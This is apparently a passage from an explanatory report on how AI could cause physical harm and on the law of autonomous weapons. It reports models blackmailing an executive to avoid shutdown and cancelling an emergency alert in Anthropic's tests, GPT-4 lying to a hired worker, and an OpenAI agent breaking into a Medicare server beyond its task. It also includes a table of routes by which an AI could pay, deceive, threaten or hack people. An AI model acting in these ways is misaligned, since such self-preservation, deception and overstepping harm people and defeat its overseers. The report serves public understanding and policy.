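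Elsewhere in the United States, the general rules on police force also apply to robots. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), an officer's use of force must be objectively reasonable. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the person poses a serious threat. A robot arguably makes lethal force harder to justify, because an officer operating it from behind a wall is in no danger and can often wait. But the suspect may still threaten other people. An operator who is not at risk may also be quicker to use lethal force.

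Since 2018, US federal law has also prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The law defines a dangerous weapon as something readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so the ban may not cover pepper spray. State law can be more specific. North Dakota's 2015 law forbids lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones.

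Schools have become an early market for that second category. In 2025 Florida set aside more than half a million dollars to test Campus Guardian Angel's drones in a few school districts. After staff raise an alarm, pilots in Texas fly the drones at an attacker and can use pepper spray or ram the person. The drones are kept in boxes inside the school, but this is still remote control because the pilots make the decisions. The company aims to distract or disable a gunman until police arrive, and officers would still have to make the arrest.

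### Locks, vehicles and gates

Confining people takes far less physical skill than arresting them. A language model that can't make a robot fold laundry could still bolt a door with a single line of text if someone had connected it to the lock.

Whether the lock would trap anyone depends on its mechanical design. Many magnetic locks open when the power fails, while other electric locks stay shut. Fire codes generally require a way out that needs no key or electricity, so the usual smart lock on a front door has a knob on the inside. Software can lock the owner out of the house, but anyone inside can still open the door by hand.

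A cyberattack on an Austrian hotel only stopped staff from making new key cards, according to the manager, and guests could open their doors from inside throughout. Newspapers had reported in January 2017 that hackers had locked guests in their rooms. Prison cells, however, are deliberately designed without inside handles. In 2013 the cell doors in a high-security wing of a Miami jail all opened at once, apparently because of a computer fault. This released people instead of confining them, but it showed that a computer could move every door in the wing.

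Driverless cars can confine people without anyone intending it. In a case reported in January 2025, a passenger filmed himself in a Waymo driverless taxi as it circled a car park in Arizona while he asked the company's support line to stop it. Waymo said the loop delayed him by about five minutes. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of another Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car's safety rule stopped it from driving at them, which helped the men keep her there. She could have left the car, but she would have had to get out beside them.

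Manual releases are little use to someone who can't reach or operate them. In September 2025 the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars after owners reported that the electronic outside handles had stopped working. Some owners could not open the doors while their children were in the back, and in four cases they broke a window. From the reports, the cause appeared to be low battery voltage, not an AI or a hacker.

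A closed gate can stop a car, but the driver may still be able to climb over it. The gate is more effective when combined with other barriers, such as a fenced yard or a tunnel, and with a guard or an armed machine that makes climbing dangerous. An AI system with access to several such devices could confine someone without any advance in robotics, but only if the person entered a space that can be closed and nobody outside broke it open.

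## How AI could act through other people and connected machines

An AI with no robot and no access to a door's lock could still get someone to lock the door through payment, deception or threats, or it could hack the computer that controls the lock. In each case it would use human hands or an existing machine's motors, so it wouldn't need better robots.

| Route | Steps | What the AI must already have | What can break the chain |
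|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Describe a task, find a worker, check the result, pay | Money it can spend and a place to post the job | The worker refuses, the marketplace rejects the job, or the account's owner blocks the payment |
| Deceiving | Invent an identity or a purpose, make a request that seems normal, answer doubts | A way to contact the person and enough knowledge to sound plausible | The person calls back on a known number, or a rule requires a colleague's approval |
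| Threatening | Find something the person fears, make the threat, demand an act | A secret or another means of harm, and a way to contact the person | The person tells the police or an employer, or the AI never gets access to private messages |
| Intruding | Find a flaw in a computer, exploit it, move on to the computer that runs the machine, send valid commands | A network path, hacking skill and knowledge of the machine | A software update, a missing connection, a mechanical limit, or an operator who takes over by hand |

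### Paying people

An early example comes from tests that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model came up with the excuse, but the researchers had set up the exercise, and one of them operated the web browser for it.

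Since February 2026, the marketplace RentAHuman has let software post jobs directly. Its website, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments until the work is done. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 jobs visible on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of them through channels built for software, some less than a minute apart, which suggests automation. But people can use those channels too, and the researchers could not rule out a human behind any particular job.

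The market also had much less activity than its number of profiles suggests. Only 37 of the 303 jobs were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no worker listed. Fourteen jobs required someone to be at a particular place.

People were still posting most of the jobs by October, the founder said in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026). A researcher quoted there examined 779 listings and found 676 labelled as human, 72 as an agent or bot and 31 as "other". Nobody can verify the labels from public data. In February, nearly every job was labelled "human", including all 99 that came through the software channels.

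An AI has chosen and managed workers for months at a shop in San Francisco. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) describes how the startup Andon Labs signed a lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

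| Case | Physical task | Who set the aim | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market, San Francisco, 2026 | Running a shop | Andon Labs set the goal of making a profit, and Luna chose most of the tasks | Andon Labs |
| Budapest, October 2026 | Holding a sign for two hours that read "An AI hired me for this job" | An artist | The artist offered $70 |
| Porto, 2026 | Walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it | Unknown | Unknown, €9 |
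| Barcelona, February 2026 | Delivering an item to a named place at an exact time | Unknown, though the account belonged to an agent called "Clawdia" | Unknown, and it isn't clear that anyone took the job |

The sign in Budapest was misleading because a human had the idea and offered the money. Luna acted with more initiative, but within a goal and budget people had given it. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. After one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, lab staff had to tell Luna to look up its own attendance policy. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

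*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, including driving cars and interacting physically with others. This overstates what people will do for money. Someone who will photograph a glacier for $10 may refuse to force a stranger into a van at any price, and someone who agrees could take the money and call the police.

Splitting a crime into harmless-looking jobs would avoid some of those refusals. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see their own task but not its purpose. One job was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face. The customer might have wanted to deliver legal papers or to stalk an ex-partner, and the worker could not easily have told which. Splitting has a limit, though, because whoever uses force on the victim can see what they are doing.

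Marketplaces could catch the cruder jobs with simple screening rules. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven, such as one that flags words about creating accounts, and together they picked out 52 jobs with only one false alarm. That result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same jobs by hand. A careful criminal could also rephrase a request to get past them.

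The agent may also refuse. About 25 Fortune journalists tried to make another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, misbehave while it bought supplies for a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter authorising a request. This is encouraging, but it is informal evidence about one agent, and anyone can run a different model without the same training.

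### Deceiving people

People can carry out a killing without knowing it. In February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died soon afterwards. Both said men had hired them for a hidden-camera prank show. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charges against them, and one of the women pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

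An AI could write the job offer and the cover story. But in Kuala Lumpur the organisers also met the women, rehearsed the prank with them and supplied the poison. An AI without a body would need people to do those things, and each of them could ask questions or talk to the police.

Impersonation avoids much of this work because the victim already trusts the person being impersonated. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to imitate the faces and voices of senior colleagues. The same trick might persuade a guard to open a gate. Calling the colleague on a known number would expose the trick, however good the imitation, unless the attacker also controlled the phone.

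A chatbot can also encourage a plan someone already has. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it had replied approvingly. Chail supplied the aim and the weapon, and it is not known whether he would have gone to the castle without the chatbot.

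### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handled a company's email, could send messages without anyone's approval, and had instructions to promote American industry. Emails it processed showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that the company was changing its own goals. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

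Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The model typically threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Some other models blackmailed him far less often. Blackmail almost disappeared when nothing threatened the model and its goals did not conflict with the company's. Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4's generation of models not to do such things reduced the rate from 96% to 37%.

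In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. The model could let him die without controlling a motor or weapon, because the heat and lack of oxygen were already killing him and somebody had given it control over the alarm system.

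The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals and put the incriminating email where the models would find it. The percentages therefore aren't estimates of how often an office assistant will blackmail somebody, but they show that the models could use a secret as a threat without anyone suggesting it, and that their safety training did not reliably prevent this. Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no such case in real use (the passage is reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

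The experiments also didn't show whether the threats would have worked, because each run ended with a message to a fictional man. A real Kyle might have responded to the threat by confessing to his wife, calling the IT department or shutting the software down early.

Newer Claude models do much better on this test. Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in it. That is progress, but the scenario had been famous for months by then, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Even if a model never blackmails anyone in 100 independent runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be as high as about 3%. For a model that handles millions of inboxes, it matters more how often anything like the scenario arises, and nobody has measured that.

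### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

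OpenAI's security team said the model had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. The model read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

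People asked for research on medical spending, and nothing published suggests that anyone asked for a break-in. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can exceed its instructions on the open internet, but it is less informative about the models that customers use.

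The breach gave the agent some control over a server that stores and displays statistics. The server has no motor, lock or firing circuit, so even complete control of it could not move anything. To control a weapon, the agent would have needed a network path from the server to the weapon's control system, a way through every barrier on that path, and commands that the weapon would accept. Nobody has suggested that such a path existed.

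The delays are more worrying than the data. OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, after a review of billions of runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, but the message sat in a public tip-off inbox for almost 36 hours before staff noticed it. A website can still be repaired after an investigation months later, but by then it is too late to stop a machine that has already moved. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that by October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer was telling an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced new measures.

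### How well AI can hack

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. The group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the plausible range is wide, from 3 to 13 months. Mythos 5, which followed in June, was modestly better.

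The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But the organisations had begun spending far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

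The British government's AI Security Institute uses a simulation called Cooling Tower, in which the attacker has to work through a network to reach an industrial control system, which operates physical machines. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had completed it. The institute reported a significant improvement on such multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

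However, the simulated networks had no staff trying to remove the attacker. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Three successes in ten show that the skill exists, but we can't use that result to estimate the odds against a real power station with staff monitoring its systems.

### What separates control networks from the internet

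A well-designed factory or power station puts several barriers between the internet and its motors. Office computers, which need email and the web, are on a separate network from the computers that operators use to run the plant, and a firewall between the two allows only a few kinds of traffic. Some plants use a data diode, a device that physically lets information flow only out of the plant's network. Managers can then read a turbine's temperature from the office, but nobody there can send the turbine a command through the diode.

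Operators work from screens, while small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers open the valves and start the motors. In dangerous plants, a separate safety system shuts the process down if pressure or temperature goes too high. Some of the last protections are purely mechanical, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the software does.

People have got past such barriers. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They sent infected email attachments to staff at electricity companies, spent months collecting passwords, and used them to enter the control networks through remote-work connections. Then they opened circuit breakers from the operators' screens. Engineers restored the power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

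Even an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, has to exchange files with the outside world. The Stuxnet program, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, probably reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB stick. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. An AI attacking such a plant would need a person to carry the stick, and it could try to pay, deceive or threaten someone to get that done.

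Many machines lack this protection. In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was reachable from the internet, and American officials said attackers in that campaign were probably using default passwords. Workers switched to manual operation, and the water supply stayed safe. Cars can be exposed too. In 2015, two researchers used a mobile phone network to disable a Jeep's transmission while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

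Armed forces keep secret information on networks separate from the internet, with encryption devices and guarded gateways for transferring files. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz got past these barriers and spread to classified American military networks, reportedly after someone plugged an infected USB stick into a laptop in the Middle East. Weapons themselves have also had weak security. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that a two-person test team needed one hour to get into one weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. The office did not name the system, and the Pentagon has had eight years to improve its security since then.

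Controlling a weapon's computer may not be enough to fire it, since a crew might have to load the gun or close a switch. Nuclear weapons also require codes and several crews. A drone that takes orders by radio gives an attacker a more direct route, if the attacker can reach it and break its encryption or steal the keys.

Suppose an attacker has to pass four independent barriers and has a 30% chance at each. A single attempt succeeds 0.3⁴ of the time, or about 0.8%. A program can keep trying without tiring, and 100 independent attempts would give it about a 56% chance of getting through at least once. These figures are invented, but they show why detecting attacks matters as much as blocking them. If defenders notice the first failed attempt and close the route, they prevent the other 99. Having no connection at all is better still, because no number of attempts can send a command over a link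 that doesn't exist.

Separation offers much less protection when the owner has already connected the AI to the machine. Scout AI's model did not have to hack the drone that blew up the truck, because the company had built a command link between them.

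## International rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but an army that connects software to a weapon must still follow the law of war when it uses that weapon. This law consists mainly of the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and unwritten rules that states accept as custom, and it governs people's attacks, whatever machine they use. Governments disagree about whether it is enough. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work on the question within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus.

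### How the law of war applies to a machine's strike

Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use helps the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a bus qualifies only while soldiers are using it. The law also protects fighters who surrender or whose wounds prevent them from fighting. Detecting a "vehicle" or "person" is therefore not enough to establish that an attack would be lawful.

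An attack is also unlawful if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The law sets no percentage for what counts as excessive. A pilot can judge this for the truck in view, but a commander who launches a drone to find and attack a truck on its own must judge it in advance for every truck in the area and anyone who might be nearby. In the earlier example, moving one detector from a military depot to a large town raised the share of wrong attacks from 16% to 95%, so the same drone could be lawful to use over the depot but not over the town.

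The third duty is to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, and must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that has no radio link. An army might argue that jamming made a link unfeasible, but a prosecutor could reply that the army should have waited or used another weapon.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from 1977, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) notes that this review is a legal obligation for many states, though the United States and Turkey, among others, have not joined the protocol. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

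Such reviews go out of date quickly when a weapon relies on software, since a developer can lower a detector's threshold afterward by changing one number. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would have states repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

### Who is responsible when a machine errs

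In the same draft, governments provisionally agreed that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That wording rules out holding the drone responsible, but it doesn't settle which person is.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including with machines. But victims need somewhere to bring a claim, and national courts usually refuse to hear cases against foreign states over acts of war.

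Punishing an individual is harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone to a military depot, and it hits an ambulance that its detector misclassified as an army truck. The commander didn't intend this, and the programmer wrote the code years earlier without knowing where the drone would fly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for such deaths, and that using these weapons would therefore be unethical. In 2013, the military lawyer Michael Schmitt replied to critics of autonomous weapons that a human always decides to deploy the weapon and is responsible for that decision.

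Schmitt's reply works well if the commander sent the drone over a crowded town knowing how often it was wrong, but less well for the depot. Still, a human pilot who honestly mistook the ambulance for an army truck would probably escape punishment too, so autonomy did not create this gap. It does leave investigators with worse evidence, because they can question a pilot, but an exploding drone usually destroys its own records.

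If the Ukrainian reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, people sent the drone to a petrol station. Unless Ukrainian forces were using that station, choosing it was probably unlawful, and a court could reach that conclusion without examining the drone's software.

### The CCW definition and three test cases

The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draw up elements of a possible agreement. It officially adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the next day, a Saturday.

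EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the definition in paragraph 25. The definition covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, and kill someone in doing so, without its operator stepping in. Before the group adopted it, In den Bosch said for the record that he understood the wording to depend on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

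**A pilot marks one truck, and the drone follows it after the radio link fails.** A simple tracker like the one on the Molniya should fall outside the definition because the pilot selected the target. In den Bosch treated a group of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles, the same way if the people planning the attack had picked it out themselves. It is less certain whether the definition covers a drone that also carries software able to choose trucks by itself. On In den Bosch's reading, that capability might be enough to include the drone even when the pilot chooses the target.

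The definition covers a drone that picks its own target from a class of objects. For example, people load "truck" into a list, and the drone decides which truck to hit. In den Bosch stated that giving a system a class of targets does not exclude it from the definition if the system makes its own selection within that class. The Russian V2U, as CSIS describes it, is this kind of drone.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a network, finds a remotely controlled gun that nobody assigned to it, and fires it. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", which suggests that somebody designed them to work together. Sari argues that the later wording, "operating together", could include much looser networks, in which different sensors and programs contribute at different moments. Read literally, that wording might make the agent and the gun an autonomous weapon as soon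 as the agent gains control.

Even so, the rules would do little about the third case. They impose duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but here the agent decided to use the gun, and an agent cannot violate a treaty. A court could ask whether the gun's owner had protected it properly. Guiding principles that CCW parties adopted in 2019 mention cybersecurity against hacking, but they aren't binding. In peacetime the law of war would not apply, which leaves criminal law, human rights law and claims for compensation against the owner or developer.

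The looser wording causes problems even in ordinary cases. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without that data, so the old wording left the station out. The new wording might make such equipment part of a weapon and subject it to an Article 36 review, and Sari doubts that governments clearly intended this.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

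The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate" human control over autonomous weapons. This is looser than "meaningful human control", the standard that the Red Cross supports. It allows for the difference between a ship's gun, such as the Phalanx, firing at missiles on the open sea and a drone hunting trucks near a town. A rule that required approval of each shot would make the Phalanx useless.

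But the phrase also let governments put off their main disagreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions the chair put to them, including whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If indirect control is enough, a commander meets the standard by setting an area, a time limit and a list of objects. Otherwise, somebody has to follow the attack as it happens, so a drone without a radio link wouldn't meet the standard.

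The adopted text did not settle this. Turkey put on record that it did not accept any requirement of constant, direct control. Turkey and In den Bosch both spoke of "control and human judgment" in the final version, and with the words in that order, it is no longer clear that the control has to be human. The order may be an accident of drafting, but the diplomats had argued over the phrase for three years and probably noticed it.

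The December draft did give the standard some practical content. It asked states to:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during it;
- make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

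An army could apply these limits by programming a drone to search four square kilometres for tanks for 30 minutes and to disable its warhead if it finds none. Nobody would need to watch the drone, but civilians' safety would still depend on how well its detector distinguished tanks from tractors, so the draft also called for realistic testing, operator training, and measures against automation bias.

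Governments also argued over predictability. Human Rights Watch objected in January that the December draft no longer required weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for them. The requirement was back by July. According to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms, and he added an explanation of what the terms required. When he presented the final report, he described a weaker-sounding requirement, that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

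### What the Red Cross would ban

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does too, but would divide banned weapons from restricted ones differently. It set out its proposed changes in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026).

| Issue | CCW draft, December 2025 | ICRC proposal, August 2026 |
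|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Keep the ban |
| Weapons that target people | No special ban, though attacks on civilians are illegal | Ban on development and use |
| Objects that weapons may attack | "Military objects", inside a defined area | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships |
| Duration, area and number of attacks | Limits on all three | Keep the limits |

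The CCW bans mostly repeat existing law, under which an army may not use any weapon, autonomous or not, that strikes civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. The December draft went somewhat further by telling states not to make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, but In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing in September. He explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. The limit on objects was also gone by then.

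The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, because they would have to recognise civilians, as well as fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces and criminals to get hold of the weapons. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary, and a machine that fires whenever its sensors detect a person can't judge whether force is necessary.

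The rule would limit targets to objects that are military by nature because other objects can change use. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, but a tank is always a military object. Navies could keep the Phalanx for shooting down missiles, and air forces could use the Harpy against military radars. Drones that look for trucks in general, or for propane tanks at petrol stations, would be illegal.

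The rule would keep armies from using autonomous weapons against infantry and supply trucks, which are the targets of much of the fighting in Ukraine. Autonomy is most useful near the front, where jamming is worst, so an army that obeyed the rule might lose to one that ignored it. The rule also would not protect everyone, since a tank's crew may be trying to surrender when the drone arrives. But people can check a target list before launch, whereas a rule that only requires weapons to "comply with the law of war" leaves them to guess what the software will do.

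In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate argued against new rules on the grounds that existing law fully applies, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. A more accurate weapon could spare civilians, but that is a reason to test weapons for accuracy, not a reason to let manufacturers legally make those that fail.

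### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states had accepted the draft as a basis for talks in September 2025 and more than 70 had done so a year later. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (the CCW's term for an added treaty) in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the discussions, suggested 2028 instead.

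The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays reports by Politico and NPR that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

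Negotiators weakened the mandate during the last night of talks, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 a.m., the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced that the 128 parties would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and that the expert group would do the work in 2027 and 2028.

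That wording leaves its legal force open. According to Politico, the final decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Jurist reports that the parties will choose between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework after the drafting, and any one party could then block the protocol.

Accounts differ on who prevented a treaty mandate. Løvold's headline and Jurist named both Russia and the United States, while Politico emphasised Russia. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. The decision was made by consensus, so there is no roll call to settle the matter. Russia clearly blocked the last version that contained the word "negotiate", but that version no longer promised a treaty. The pro-treaty states had already dropped the protocol in the hope of winning over both Russia and the United States, so it would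 be wrong to blame Russia alone. Løvold favours a treaty, but the wording he reports matches the other accounts.

A Brazilian diplomat said the countries seeking rules had softened their position for fear of leaving with nothing. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. In September, Swiss delegates had described the expert group's text as the minimum needed to move on. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the result.

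### What the General Assembly's votes can do

No single country can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly. In 2025, 156 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution asking the CCW to complete its draft "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The 2026 resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations". On 29 October, 163 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 9 abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

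The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty because the resolution called for "an instrument" without specifying that it be binding. Britain, Japan and South Korea did not vote against the resolution, but the EU diplomats counted them as opponents of binding rules. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

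Resolutions of this kind are recommendations and do not oblige states to negotiate. The Assembly can, however, adopt a treaty by vote, without consensus. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required everyone's agreement. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could try the same approach.

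A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined. The UN General Assembly launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Without Russia and the United States, a treaty on autonomous weapons might change what other countries build and sell, but it would not restrain two of the armies most likely to use them.

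### Verification and armed groups

As with nuclear command systems, inspectors can't see from outside what a drone's software does, and its owner could change it after they leave. Reading the code might help, but Turkey has formally stated that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. The December draft relied on states to investigate their own incidents and to voluntarily exchange information about weapon reviews.

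Some limits would be easier to check than others. By examining a drone or its captured wreckage, an inspector could find that it has no receiver and so can't take an order to stop. If a treaty required drones to transmit or store records of each attack, investigators could compare the target list with what the drone hit, but a government could withhold or alter those records. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had only wreckage to work from.

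Armed groups can't join the CCW, but the law of war already binds them when they are parties to a conflict. The December draft would also have states prevent and punish violations by people on their territory, but this would do little where a government has lost control. The parts for these weapons are cheap, and a group that already attacks civilians is unlikely to follow a protocol on target selection.

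A treaty could still make autonomous weapons harder to get by restricting the companies and governments that supply them. After the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, the legal trade in them almost disappeared, although armed groups kept making their own. In September, Armenia asked for the expert group's text to address transfers of autonomous weapons and the danger of their ending up in the wrong hands. The revised draft under discussion at the time did not cover this.

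## National rules and company limits on autonomous weapons

While the treaty talks continue, most of the specific limits on autonomous weapons come from governments' rules for their own forces and from contracts with suppliers. The best-known rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does one or the other. When the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, then an official there, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

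### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out what has to happen before an American company can sell the Pentagon, for example, a drone that searches an area for enemy trucks and dives into one.

Officials begin by classifying the weapon. Under the directive, as in most definitions, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The truck-hunting drone is autonomous, while a drone that follows a truck its pilot has locked onto is semi-autonomous. A drone with both modes needs the same approval as an autonomous one, even if pilots usually choose its targets. The CCW definition is less clear about drones with both modes.

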